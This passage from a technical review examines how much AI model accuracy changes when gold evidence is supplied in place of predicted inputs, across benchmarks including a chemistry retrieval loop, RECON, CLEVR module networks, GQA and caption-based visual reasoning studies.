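Khodadad and colleagues first reported results on 971 questions, after dropping those that every model they tested had answered incorrectly. With gold paragraphs, GPT-4o answered 668 of the 971 correctly (68.80%). On the later set of 1,186 questions, it also answered 668 correctly with gold paragraphs (56.32%). The 215 additional questions therefore added no correct answers, as one would expect if the later set had restored the dropped questions.

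If it did, the gold score includes questions selected partly because models had failed them, while the loop was a fresh attempt. This would exaggerate GPT-4o's negative gap, but the gap would still be negative without it. GPT-4o answered 972 questions correctly in the loop. Even if these included all 215 additional questions, the other 757 would be 78.0% of the original set, 9 points above its gold score on that set. The step-by-step run was also a fresh attempt, so the same selection may have inflated its gain.

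### Recoveries and regressions

A net gap also conceals how many answers changed in each direction. A recovery is a question that the model gets wrong with gold paragraphs but right in the loop, and a regression is the reverse. With both expressed as shares of all the questions,

oracle gap = regressions − recoveries

Astaraki and colleagues report the share of questions that each model answered correctly in the loop but missed both with gold paragraphs and with no context. This share is a minimum for recoveries because it excludes questions that the model answered correctly from memory but missed with gold paragraphs. Subtracting the net gain from this share gives a minimum for regressions.

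| Model | Solved only in the loop | Net gain over gold | Minimum regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 25.64 points | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6% | 16.86 points | 8.7% |
| Mistral Large | 13.8% | 2.70 points | 11.1% |

Mistral Large solved about 164 questions only in the loop, but its total rose by just 32, so it must have missed at least 132 questions in the loop that it could answer with the gold paragraphs. Although the gap was only −2.70, the loop and the gold paragraphs led the model to solve quite different questions.

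Some of this turnover may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently when its prompt changes slightly. That would produce both recoveries and regressions even if the loop had no overall effect. A second gold run with a reworded prompt would show how much turnover to expect from rewording alone.

The loop can also make a model lose an answer it has already found. One question asks which class of ligands (molecules that attach to a metal) works alongside a certain group of compounds in catalysts. The first search returned a sentence naming both the group, organophosphorus compounds, and the answer, N-heterocyclic carbenes. Later searches kept returning text about phosphines, which are organophosphorus compounds, and the model answered "phosphine ligands".

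On questions the models couldn't answer from memory, the retrieved text contained the right answer in 87.3% of the cases the loop got wrong. Astaraki and colleagues classify these as failures to combine evidence, although some are closer to disputes over wording. In one, the model answered "actinide chemistry" instead of "uranium chemistry", and uranium is an actinide.

The search loop also led the models to miss an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without context. The rate was 14.1% for Mistral Large and 2.7% for the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

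Models could often answer a question without the full chain of evidence. On questions a model had missed without context, accuracy was 77.9% when the retrieval loop found something about every hop, and still 49.2% when at least one hop was missing. As with HotpotQA, many of these questions seem to allow a shortcut.

### RECON: gold evidence in a different form

Gold evidence can also do worse because it comes in a different form. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests models on long case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. A program builds each case as a structured record of events, evidence and the links between them, and computes the answers from that record. A language model then turns the record into a narrative of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. In the gold condition, the answering model receives the structured record instead of the narrative.

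The table compares the best accuracy with the record and the best with the full narrative.

| Task | Structured record | Narrative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide between conflicting accounts | 88.9% | 27.8% | +61.1 |
| Find which conclusions fail when evidence is withdrawn | 81.8% | 18.2% | +63.6 |
| Put a chain of evidence in order | 77.3% | 18.2% | +59.1 |
| Work out what would have happened otherwise | 41.2% | 23.5% | +17.6 |
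| Check records against a time window | 33.3% | 20.0% | +13.3 |
| Retrieve facts about time and order | 23.5% | 35.3% | −11.8 |

The record helps most on tasks that rely heavily on its links between events. On the last task, which includes questions about which of two events came first, the best score with the record is 12 points below the best score with the narrative. Those scores may come from different models, but individual models also did worse with the record. On a scale that allows partial credit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.348 with the record and 0.490 with the narrative, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.329 and 0.427.

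Arya explains the reversal by saying that the record omits narrative detail that these questions are about. This is hard to reconcile with how the benchmark works, because the program derives every answer from the structured record, the narrator may not add facts, and the gold-condition prompt includes a statement that every fact the model needs is present. One sample question is whether a phone signal at a hotel came before a detective's alibi check, and answering it requires only two timestamps.

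The facts may instead be harder to find in the record. Prompts with the record average about 79,000 tokens for GPT-5.1 and 95,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 65,000 and 68,000 for prompts with the narrative. People who received only the relevant part of the record and matching excerpts from the narrative got 90% of these questions right, though they saw only ten.

The 12-point difference may also come from very few questions. Arya doesn't report the counts behind its percentages, but 23.5% and 35.3% match 4 and 6 correct answers out of 17.

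## CLEVR module networks: gold layouts in training and at test

The gold paragraphs in the chemistry benchmark may have lacked facts that its questions needed. CLEVR, a benchmark of questions about computer-generated pictures, avoids that problem because its generator builds each question from the exact steps that answer it. Even so, a network that had learned to copy these steps became about 5 points more accurate after further training let it depart from them.

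### Questions built from programs

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 generated images and nearly a million questions. Each image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, which come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The generator picks the objects at random, records them in a scene graph and then renders the picture from it, so the scene graph is complete.

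The questions come from 90 families, each of which pairs the outline of a program with several wordings. For "How many red things are there?", the generator puts "red" into an outline and gets

`count(filter_color(red, scene()))`

This program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. Running it on the scene graph gives the correct answer. The generator rejects questions that are ambiguous, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when there are several such cubes. It also rejects that question if the scene has only one cube, because a reader could then ignore the sphere. Many HotpotQA questions allow this kind of shortcut.

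A researcher can replace a system's representation of the image with the gold scene graph, or the program it predicts from the question with the gold program. The experiments below concern the program.

### From a question to a network

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) proposed building a different neural network for each question. Each network is made of modules, which are smaller networks that each perform one kind of operation. A layout specifies which modules to use and how to connect them. In this first version, a grammar parser and hand-written rules produced the layout, but the parser didn't work on CLEVR's long questions.

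Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, replaced the parser with a neural network that predicts the layout. Their example "How many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" goes through these steps:

1. The layout predictor reads the question and writes three module names, "find", "relocate" and "count", which stand for `count(relocate(find()))`.
2. It also decides which words each module should use. "Find" gets mainly "matte ball", and "relocate" gets "size".
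3. "Find" compares its words with the image features in each cell of a 15-by-10 grid. It returns an attention map, which gives each cell a weight and should be highest where the ball is.
4. "Relocate" turns this into a new map that highlights the other objects of the same size.
5. "Count" converts the second map into a score for each possible answer.

On one test image with a green matte ball, the model finds the ball, highlights the four other objects of the same size and answers 4. The modules, including "find", start out random and learn their functions through training on questions and answers.

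In CLEVR's own functions, the program for this question would be longer:

`count(same_size(unique(filter_shape(sphere, filter_material(rubber, scene())))))`

Hu and colleagues therefore wrote rules to convert programs into layouts. The rules simplify the program so that every intermediate step produces an attention map, then match each remaining function to the module that seems closest. Hu and colleagues call the results expert layouts and use them as the gold layouts in their experiments. Because these layouts are hand-made translations of the gold programs, they may fit the modules poorly even when the programs are correct.

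### Learning from labels and learning by search

Hu and colleagues trained their network in three ways. In the first, the network searched for layouts using only the answers. It sampled a layout for each question, built the network, checked the answer and made layouts that worked well more likely in future. If l is a layout and p(l | q) is the probability that the predictor assigns it for question q, training tries to minimise the expected error:

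L = E over l from p(l | q) of [answer loss with layout l]

This requires reinforcement learning, because a layout is a discrete choice and ordinary gradient training can't pass through it.

In the second way, the predictor learned to imitate the expert layouts while the modules learned to answer questions with them. The third way started with this imitation, then discarded the expert layouts and continued with search. The table also includes the older network of Andreas and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues trained on the same expert layouts.

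| Network | How it got its layouts | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Older module network | Expert layouts | 72.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Search from answers alone | 69.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Imitation of expert layouts | 78.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Imitation, then search | 83.7% |

None of the last three networks receives an expert layout at test time, so the differences between them measure the effect of training, not of substituting gold layouts. A module network cannot run without a layout, so there is no empty condition and the recovered fraction cannot be computed.

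The network trained with search but no labels scored 69.0%, the one trained with labels but no search scored 78.9%, and the one trained with both scored 83.7%. Adding labels to search therefore raised accuracy by 14.7 points, and adding search to labels raised it by 4.8. The 9.9-point difference between the first two networks doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because only the first used search.

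The search that added the last 4.8 points, bringing accuracy to 83.7%, used only questions and answers, but it depended on earlier training with gold layouts. From a random start, the same search reached only 69.0%, barely above the 68.5% scored by a network with attention but no modules.

### Why the search needed a good start

At the start of training, modules such as "find" haven't learned their functions. Even the ideal layout then gives a random answer, so the predictor gets no signal to favor it. The modules, in turn, can't learn their functions from layouts that put them in the wrong places. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in a similar system, whose program generator must write correct programs before the functions in them have any meaning. Imitation solves the problem by giving the modules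 sensible layouts from the first step.

The benefit of imitation varied widely by question type. On questions about whether two objects have the same size, colour, material or shape, search alone scored between 49% and 54%, roughly chance. Imitation raised three of these four scores to between 85% and 89%. It added only 2.4 points on questions about the size of a single object, and it did worse than search alone on whether two counts are equal (68.2% against 71.6%).

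The large number of possible layouts is only part of the difficulty. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, gave a three-module network only two layouts to choose from. One example question was whether a letter A is to the left of a letter B. In the tree layout, two modules each look for one character and the third checks the relation between them. In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next.

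With the tree layout fixed by hand, the network could answer questions about new pairs of characters even when each first character had appeared in training with only one partner. When it had to learn from answers which layout to use, it often failed to converge on the tree. Presumably both layouts could fit the training questions, so training on the answers did little to favour the one that generalises.

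### Better than the expert

Hu and colleagues report that their predictor reproduced the expert layouts almost perfectly. Giving the imitation network the expert layouts at test time would therefore hardly have changed its 78.9% answer accuracy. A researcher who measured only this change, the oracle gap, might conclude that better layouts would not help.

The later search suggests otherwise. In one example, the network had wrongly answered whether two objects are made of the same material. The search found a layout with an extra "filter" module, which removed attention from an empty part of the image before the comparison, and the network then answered correctly. The original program doesn't need this step because it runs on a scene graph, where an object is either present or absent. Neural modules pass each other blurry attention maps, and cleaning one up can help.

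The score with expert layouts was therefore not an upper bound. It is less clear how much of the 4.8-point gain came from better layouts, because the search stage also continued to train the modules. Hu and colleagues point to the questions that compare two objects' colours, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 82.8%, as a sign that the expert layouts were not optimal. But the older network scored 74.4% on these questions after training on the same expert layouts, so the layouts can't have been the only obstacle. The newer modules may have needed more training. Running the final network with the expert layouts would have shown how much of the gain came from the layouts themselves.

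The results on SHAPES, a smaller dataset that Andreas and colleagues created, also show how much depends on the modules. SHAPES has 244 yes/no questions about coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid, such as whether there is a red triangle above a blue shape.

| Network | Layouts in training | Layouts at test | SHAPES accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older module network | Gold | Gold | 90.80% |
| Hu and colleagues | Gold, by imitation | Its own | 100.00% |
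| Hu and colleagues | Its own, by search | Its own | 96.19% |

The network that used no gold layouts scored 5.4 points higher than the older one, which was given them even at test time. In Hu and colleagues' design, gold layout labels added 3.8 points on SHAPES, compared with 14.7 on CLEVR. Searching for layouts is much easier on SHAPES, whose training questions use only 164 different layouts of up to six modules. CLEVR has about 450,000 different programs, some with 20 steps.

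### How many gold programs are enough?

Hu and colleagues used either all of CLEVR's training programs or none, while Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues tried amounts in between. Their system has a program generator, which turns the question into a program, and an execution engine, which builds a network of modules from the program and runs it on the image. They trained the generator on a small set of gold programs, trained the modules on the programs the generator produced, and then trained both together using only the answers.

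*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) needed far fewer programs with an executor made of hand-written Python functions instead of learned modules. The executor ran the programs on a list of objects that a vision network had extracted from the image.

| System | Gold programs in training | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, learned modules | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues, learned modules | 18,000 | 95.4% |
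| Johnson and colleagues, learned modules | About 700,000 | 96.9% |
| Yi and colleagues, hand-written functions | 90 | 74.4% |
| Yi and colleagues, hand-written functions | 180 | 89.5% |
| Yi and colleagues, hand-written functions | 270 | 99.8% |

In the first system, going from 9,000 to 18,000 programs adds 6.8 points, and the remaining 680,000 or so add only 1.5 more. A set of 18,000 covers at most 4% of CLEVR's different programs, so the generator must have learned how to build programs rather than just memorised them.

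The 270 programs in the second system are three from each question family. So few suffice because Yi and colleagues wrote the functions themselves, so "count" counts correctly before training starts. A correct program gets the right answer whenever the object list is right, and learning from answers works well from the beginning. They also trained the vision network on 4,000 images with labels for every object's outline, position and attributes. Counting only the gold programs leaves out the functions and the image labels, and so understates how much the system depends on supplied information.

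A system can also answer correctly using a wrong program. Yi and colleagues found that Johnson and colleagues' system recovers only about half of the gold programs after training on 9,000. If that holds for the version that scored 88.6%, at least 38% of all questions got a correct answer from a program that didn't match the gold one. Some of these programs are equivalent to the gold version, but Yi and colleagues show others that are long and wrong yet still produce the right answer. Replacing such a program with the gold one would change how the system reached its answer but might not change the score.

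### Changing the programs while the modules stay fixed

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Hu and colleagues did not. They first trained their system only on CLEVR questions with short programs. It scored 55.3% on questions with long programs because the generator kept producing programs that were too short. They then froze the modules and trained the generator further on questions of all lengths, without any more gold programs. Accuracy on the long questions rose to 77.8%. Because the modules did not change, the whole 22.5-point gain came from better programs, which the generator learned to produce by building on its earlier training with gold ones.

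Training only the program generator on questions that people had written about CLEVR images, along with their answers, raised accuracy on such questions from 54.0% to 66.6%. The human-written questions have no gold programs, and some can't have one. For example, "What color is the object with a unique shape?" would need a step that isn't in CLEVR's list of functions.

The modules can be trained on gold programs or on generated ones. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, report that the choice made no difference to the accuracy of Johnson and colleagues' system, but they give no figures. They trained their own network, TbD-net, on gold programs for simplicity. Johnson and colleagues had found that using generated programs lowered accuracy by about 3 points, some of which they recovered by training the program generator and the modules together.

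The two findings are compatible if they come from generators of different quality. Johnson and colleagues mention the loss while discussing generators trained on limited numbers of gold programs. A generator trained on all 700,000 produces programs almost identical to the gold ones, so swapping them should change very little.

At test time, TbD-net had to use generated programs, because CLEVR's public test set doesn't include gold ones. It scored 99.1%, so gold programs could add at most 0.9 points. (The lack of public test programs also raises a question about the older network's 72.1%, since Hu and colleagues don't explain where its layouts came from at test time.)

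Some researchers use gold programs only to prevent the program generator's errors from affecting their results. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) does this to study how module design affects generalisation. Such an experiment can show which modules work best with correct layouts, but not how well a complete system would perform.

### The same labels with a different architecture

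If labels are valuable because search is hard, they should matter less in a network that doesn't need this kind of search. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) introduces such a network, Stack-NMN. At each step, it runs all the modules and averages their outputs, with weights it predicts from the question, instead of choosing one module. Because a small change in a weight causes a small change in the answer, ordinary gradient training can improve the layout and the modules together. A memory stack stores attention maps for later steps, such as a comparison of two objects.

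By the end of training, even without layout labels, the network puts about 98% of the weight on a single module at each step, so averaging over the modules is close to choosing one.

| Network | Without layout labels | With layout labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout search, 2017 | 69.0% | 83.7% | 14.7 points |
| Stack-NMN, 2018 | 93.0% | 96.5% | 3.5 points |

The same labels raised accuracy by 14.7 points in N2NMN and 3.5 in Stack-NMN, so their benefit depends on the model as well as the benchmark. The training method largely explains N2NMN's lower accuracy without labels, though the 2017 results alone might have suggested that answers don't contain enough information to learn good layouts from. Johnson and colleagues' 2017 system depends on labels even more. According to the Stack-NMN paper, it doesn't converge at all without program labels.

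The comparison has two weaknesses. Stack-NMN also used a stronger image network, ResNet-101 instead of VGG-16, which probably explains some of its higher scores. Gains in percentage points can also be misleading when accuracy is already high. Labels cut the error rate roughly in half in both networks, from 31.0% to 16.3% in the older one and from 7.0% to 3.5% in Stack-NMN, but Stack-NMN had far fewer errors to remove.

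The 3.5-point figure is not very precise either. *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (Pahuja, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports 91.4% for its own copy of Stack-NMN trained without layout labels, which would put the value of the labels nearer to 5 points. But when Stack-NMN also learned to locate objects from descriptions, its score without labels rose to 93.9% and the difference shrank to 2.6 points. The extra task apparently taught the modules some of what they would have learned from the layouts.

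Layout labels raised Stack-NMN's accuracy by 0.5 points on one set of questions about real photographs and lowered it by 0.1 points on another. These questions depend more on recognising objects than on combining steps, and their layouts came from a grammar parser, which makes them less reliable than CLEVR's. On CLEVR itself, MAC, a network that repeats one general-purpose step instead of choosing among modules, reached 98.9% accuracy without program labels.

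Layout labels may also make a network's layouts a poorer guide to how it works. In the Stack-NMN study, people predicted from a network's intermediate steps whether its final answer was right. They were correct 62.5% of the time for the network trained without layout labels and 54.5% for the one trained with them, where chance is 50%. Yet they rated the second network's steps as slightly clearer. The paper suggests that a network can learn to produce the expected layout without solving the problem that way. The margins of error on the two accuracy figures overlap, so the evidence is weak.

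### When language models write the programs

Newer systems mostly avoid program labels. In VisProg, a general language model writes the program after seeing a few examples, and the program calls ready-made vision models to detect objects and answer simple questions about parts of the image. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the vision models caused most of VisProg's errors.

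A gold program would not correct those errors, so Wan and colleagues trained the vision models instead, using only the final answers. They faced the same obstacle as Hu and colleagues, because a program that commits to one detected object blocks gradient training. Their solution resembles Stack-NMN's. It considers every candidate region k that the detector proposes and weights the answer from each by the region's probability:

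P(answer) = sum over k of P(answer | region k) × P(region k)

With BLIP answering the simple questions, this training raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about real photographs. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVRv2, which uses pairs of photographs, and from 44.9% to 64.9% on a set of questions about Open Images pictures. The training did not change the language model that writes the programs, so the gains came from the vision models.

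## CLEVR and GQA: gold scene graphs crossed with gold programs

A researcher can supply CLEVR's gold programs and gold scene graphs separately and then together to compare how much accuracy is lost to misreading the question and how much to misreading the image. Both losses are small on CLEVR. On GQA, which uses photographs, gold scene graphs raised one system's accuracy from 40% to 95%. This gain overstates how much improving vision would help, because GQA's answers come from the same annotations as its scene graphs.

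### Four combinations on CLEVR

Shi, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, built a module network that runs on a scene graph instead of a grid of image features. Each object is a node, and each relation between two objects is an edge. To answer "How many objects are left of the red cube?", the network weights each node by how well it matches "red cube" and each edge by how well it matches "left". It then moves the node weights along the edges:

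a′ = norm(Wᵀa)

Here, *a* is the list of node weights, *W* contains the edge weights, and *norm* divides all values by the largest one if any exceeds 1. The new weights should be highest for the objects to the left of the cube, and an output module turns the sum of these weights into a number.

Shi and colleagues ran all four combinations on CLEVR's validation questions, since the public test set has no gold graphs.

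| CLEVR | Gold program | Predicted program |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold scene graph** | 100% | 99.9% |
| **Detected scene graph** | 97.9% | 97.8% |

The gold graph adds 2.1 points with either program, and the gold program adds 0.1 points with either graph.

The two rows come from different models, though, which Shi and colleagues trained separately. In the gold-graph model, a node consists of four label codes, for colour, shape, size and material, and a module that needs an object's colour extracts the colour code. In the detected-graph model, a node holds visual features without labels, so the modules must also learn what "red" and "cube" look like. That model has 0.55 million parameters, against 0.22 million for the gold-graph model. The 2.1-point difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of swapping gold graphs into a fixed answering stage, because the gold graph also removes the part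 of recognition that happens inside the modules.

Shi and colleagues also deliberately used a rough detector because they wanted noisy graphs. They built it from the attention modules of TbD-net, and it sometimes misplaced objects or merged neighbouring ones. Most of the 2.1 points are due to this particular detector, since Yi and colleagues reached their 99.8% without gold graphs.

A few errors involve objects that are hard to see. One question asks whether there are any red rubber cylinders. There is one, but a large brown cylinder hides most of it, and the detector missed it. The gold graph lists it like any other object.

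### Familiar shapes in new colours

CLEVR-CoGenT changes the colours between training and testing. In condition A, every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. Shi and colleagues trained on condition A only. Their detected-graph model still scored about 98% on new images from condition A, but not on condition B:

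| CoGenT, condition B | Gold program | Predicted program |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold scene graph** | 100% | 99.9% |
| **Detected scene graph** | 72.2% | 72.1% |

The perception gap has grown from 2.1 points to 27.8, while the program gap is still 0.1 because the questions are no harder to parse. In the failures that Shi and colleagues show, the model uses colour to classify objects as cubes or cylinders, which worked perfectly in training, so it doesn't recognise a purple cube as a cube.

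CoGenT was designed to test whether a model can recognise new combinations of shape and colour, such as a purple cube. The gold graph supplies the label "cube", so the gold-graph model's 100% in the top row doesn't show that it can do this. The score does show that nothing else in the task depends on the old pairings.

Yi and colleagues ran a better-controlled version with their hand-written executor. They left the executor and the question parser alone and changed only the vision network:

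| Vision network | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Trained on A, with shape recognised from greyscale images | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Trained on ordinary CLEVR images | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Trained on A, then adjusted on 1,000 images from B | 64.9% | 98.9% |

Hiding the colours from the shape recogniser added 34.5 points without using a gold graph at test time or any images from condition B. A large oracle gap can therefore have a simple cause and an easy remedy. The remedy in the last row failed because the network only replaced one colour rule with its opposite.

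### GQA and an executor with nothing to learn

GQA has 22 million questions about 130,000 photographs. As in CLEVR, the questions come from a generator and have gold programs. The training and validation photographs also have gold scene graphs, which draw on human annotations, but the photographs in the smaller test-dev set don't.

Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, wrote an executor for these programs that has no trained parameters. Everything it knows about a photograph comes from a separate network, which estimates the probability that a word such as "chair" applies to an object, or that "left of" applies to a pair of objects. The executor combines these probabilities by fixed rules:

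- To filter objects by a property, it multiplies each object's current probability by the probability that the object has the property.
- For "not", it subtracts the probability from 1.
- For "all", it multiplies the probabilities of all the objects.
- For "there is", it computes 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ), the probability that at least one object qualifies.

Suppose a photograph contains two objects. Their probabilities of being a chair are 0.9 and 0.2, and each has a 0.5 probability of being broken. Filtering for broken chairs multiplies these to give 0.45 and 0.10, so the probability that there is a broken chair is 1 − 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.505. With a threshold of 0.5, the executor answers yes. For an open question, such as what colour a chair is, it tries each plausible colour and picks the most probable.

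A gold scene graph makes every probability 0 or 1, so the rules become ordinary logic. With gold graphs and gold programs, the executor answered 96% of the validation questions correctly. Amizadeh and colleagues inspected the other 4% of questions by hand and found that almost all involved a mistake in the gold graph or the gold program.

For test-dev, they trained the probability network on questions and answers, using object features from Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. They also tested the same features with MAC, the general-purpose network that did well on CLEVR without program labels, and LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on large collections of images and text. The last two columns split the questions by whether the executor had answered them correctly with gold programs.

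| System | All test-dev questions | Questions the executor got right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, gold programs | 51.86% | 100% by definition | 0% by definition |
| Executor, parsed programs | 51.45% | 97.61% | 1.81% |
| Executor, parsed programs, with calibration | 54.76% | 93.68% | 12.91% |
| MAC, no programs | 55.37% | 76.30% | 30.54% |
| LXMERT, no programs | 61.07% | 82.13% | 38.43% |

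Gold programs add only 0.4 points, about as little as on CLEVR. The drop from 96% to 51.86% suggests a perception gap of about 44 points, but the estimate is rough because the two scores come from different questions.

MAC and LXMERT beat the executor by 3.5 and 9.2 points without seeing a gold program. Following the right steps exactly is therefore not the best way to use these image features. However, both models miss many questions that the executor answers correctly.

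### Do the executor's failures show missing information?

Amizadeh and colleagues argue that if the executor gets a question wrong, the image features lack the information needed to identify everything the question mentions. If it gets the question right, they say, perception alone was enough. On this view, the questions it missed form a "hard" set, and another model's score on them measures how well that model reasons despite imperfect vision.

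The argument holds only if the probability network extracts everything useful from the features. That network has three hidden layers and was trained only on final answers, so it may well have missed things. Amizadeh and colleagues do assume a reasonable architecture, and they note that the hard questions are hard for these particular features, not impossible in general. But LXMERT answers 38% of the hard questions from the same features. Amizadeh and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from its earlier training, which could compensate for missing visual information. LXMERT could equally have extracted details from the features that the executor's network missed.

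The executor's rules can also lose information because they treat statements about different objects as independent given the image features. Suppose a detector draws three overlapping boxes around one dog and gives each a 0.3 probability of being a cat. The "there is" rule returns 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, so the executor outputs that there is a cat. This error can't happen when every probability is 0 or 1, so the 96% score with gold graphs doesn't show that the rules handle uncertain input well.

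The calibration result supports the same conclusion. Amizadeh and colleagues froze the probability network and added a small network that rescales the executor's probabilities according to the words in the program. On hard questions with two possible answers, accuracy rose from 4.42% to 37.82%. The added network's only inputs are the program's words and the existing probabilities, not the image. Either those probabilities already contained the information in badly scaled form, or the added network learned which answers are common. The first explanation would contradict the claim that the features lacked the information, and the experiment can't rule it out.

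Correct answers are ambiguous too, because the executor can be right by chance. It answered 65% of the two-option questions correctly, which Amizadeh and colleagues take to mean that the features were sufficient for about two thirds of them. But if it was right half the time when the features were insufficient, it would score 65% even if they were sufficient for only 30% of the questions (0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65).

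### When the graph and the answers share their mistakes

In *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled comparison on GQA's validation set, keeping a symbolic executor fixed and replacing only its predicted scene graph with the gold one. Accuracy rose from 40.49% to 95.26%, an oracle gap of nearly 55 points.

The predicted graphs were very poor. The detector had to choose among 1,703 kinds of objects, and its mean average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of how well a detector finds and names objects, was 4.85. An executor that matches symbols exactly fails if the graph has "automobile" where the program has "car".

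But some of the 55 points have little to do with vision. GQA gives each question a single answer, derived from the annotations that also make up the gold graph. Yang and colleagues describe several ways in which a sensible answer can lose:

- In one photograph, a man and a snowboard are both in the air. Either would answer "What is in the sky?", but the annotations cover only one of the reasonable answers.
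- Another photograph shows two napkins, one on each side of a table. The question asks where the napkin is, and only "right" counts as correct.
- "Child" is wrong if the annotator wrote "boy", and "person" is wrong if the annotator wrote "man".

A model that works from the photograph has to predict which object the annotator meant and which word the annotator chose. The gold graph supplies both, so substituting it for the predicted graph removes ambiguity as well as visual errors, much as HotpotQA's gold sentences remove rival answers.

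Annotation errors can move S_gold in either direction. If the graph conflicts with the program or the answer, the gold condition loses a point, as in most of the 4% that Amizadeh and colleagues inspected. If an object is missing from both the graph and the answer key, the gold condition gains a point for matching the wrong answer, and inspecting its failures won't reveal the error. A score of 96% is therefore little help in estimating how many errors of this kind GQA contains. People answering the same questions from the photographs would provide a better reference.

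Yang and colleagues also used the gold graphs for intermediate supervision. They ran the gold programs on the gold graphs to find which objects each step should select, then trained an executor and the graph detector to reproduce those selections. Without gold graphs at test time, the new system scored 58.49%, closing a third of the gap. Of the 18-point gain, about 3 points came from keeping the detector's probabilities instead of only its top labels, and the other 15 came from the step-by-step training.

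They also fed the models random object features, which is close to an empty condition. The symbolic executor's score fell from 40.49% with real input to 6.99%. The Meta Module Network, which also follows programs but works with learned features, fell from 68.87% to 37.12%. It leads by 28 points with real input, but the two systems gain about the same from the image (33.50 points for the executor and 31.75 for the network), so much of the lead seems to come from guessing well from the question. Random features may mislead a model more than no features would, so these baselines are approximate.

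### Written descriptions in place of images

Current vision-language models answer directly from an image and a question, without producing a scene graph. To separate perception from reasoning, researchers often replace the image with a correct written description. The change of format could itself affect the score. Researchers can check for this by having the model answer from its own description. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) did this with four models, which described each image without seeing the question. Their average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower with their own descriptions than with the images.

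*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on physics and geometry problems, giving them the image, their own caption of it, a human-written caption, or only the question. The per-model physics averages conflict with the per-benchmark results, so the geometry figures are more reliable. The geometry figures are percentages averaged over two benchmarks.

| Model | Question only | Image | Own caption | Human caption |
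|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.9 | 32.8 | 28.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 19.0 | 30.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 14.3 | 30.3 | 28.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.4 | 39.4 | 35.0 | 46.4 |

Four of the models score 7 to 21 points higher with human captions than with the image. Gemini scores 2 points higher with human captions than with the image, but 4.4 points lower than with its own captions. Jaiswal and colleagues write that human captions gave every model its best accuracy, but the Gemini results in their table contradict this. Writing a caption gives a model extra computation before it answers, and Gemini's captions may also have included details that the human ones left out.

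The effect of human captions differs sharply between the two benchmarks. On Geometry3K, which has school-level problems that often can't be solved without the figure, the five models average 46.9% with the image and 73.2% with the human caption. On competition problems from OlympiadBench, they average 32.1% and 32.4%. Even with correct captions, the models fail to solve about two thirds of the competition problems, so reasoning looks like the main obstacle there. Perception may still contribute, since a caption may fail to convey a complicated figure.

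A description can also give away the answer. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, tested two models on edited photographs of familiar things, such as a pig with an extra leg. When asked how many legs the pig has, the models tend to give the usual number. They answered 4% to 11% of such questions correctly from the image and 98% to 100% from a text description. But the text states the count, so the gold condition only requires copying a number, and the gap of about 90 points does not measure how well the models reason.

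Ding and colleagues learned more by asking the models to draw a box around each leg or other part. Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of the questions but answered only 4.2% correctly. On roughly a quarter of the questions, it located every part and still gave a wrong count. This error comes from a conflict between what the model sees and what it expects, rather than from a failure to see or to reason from a description. Replacing the image with text removes that conflict, so it can't reveal the error.

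On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with figures, the same model gained much more from reasoning than from gold text. With written reasoning and a vote over five attempts, it scored 72.5% from the image and 75.9% from a text version of the problem. Without them, it scored 54.1% from the image and 49.5% from the text.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) presented identical mathematics problems as text and as pictures of the text. Accuracy averaged 7.2 points lower with pictures, yet the models had extracted the content correctly in 92% of the wrong answers. This suggests that models reason less well from an image even when they can read it. The 92% overstates this effect because it includes problems the models would also have missed as text.

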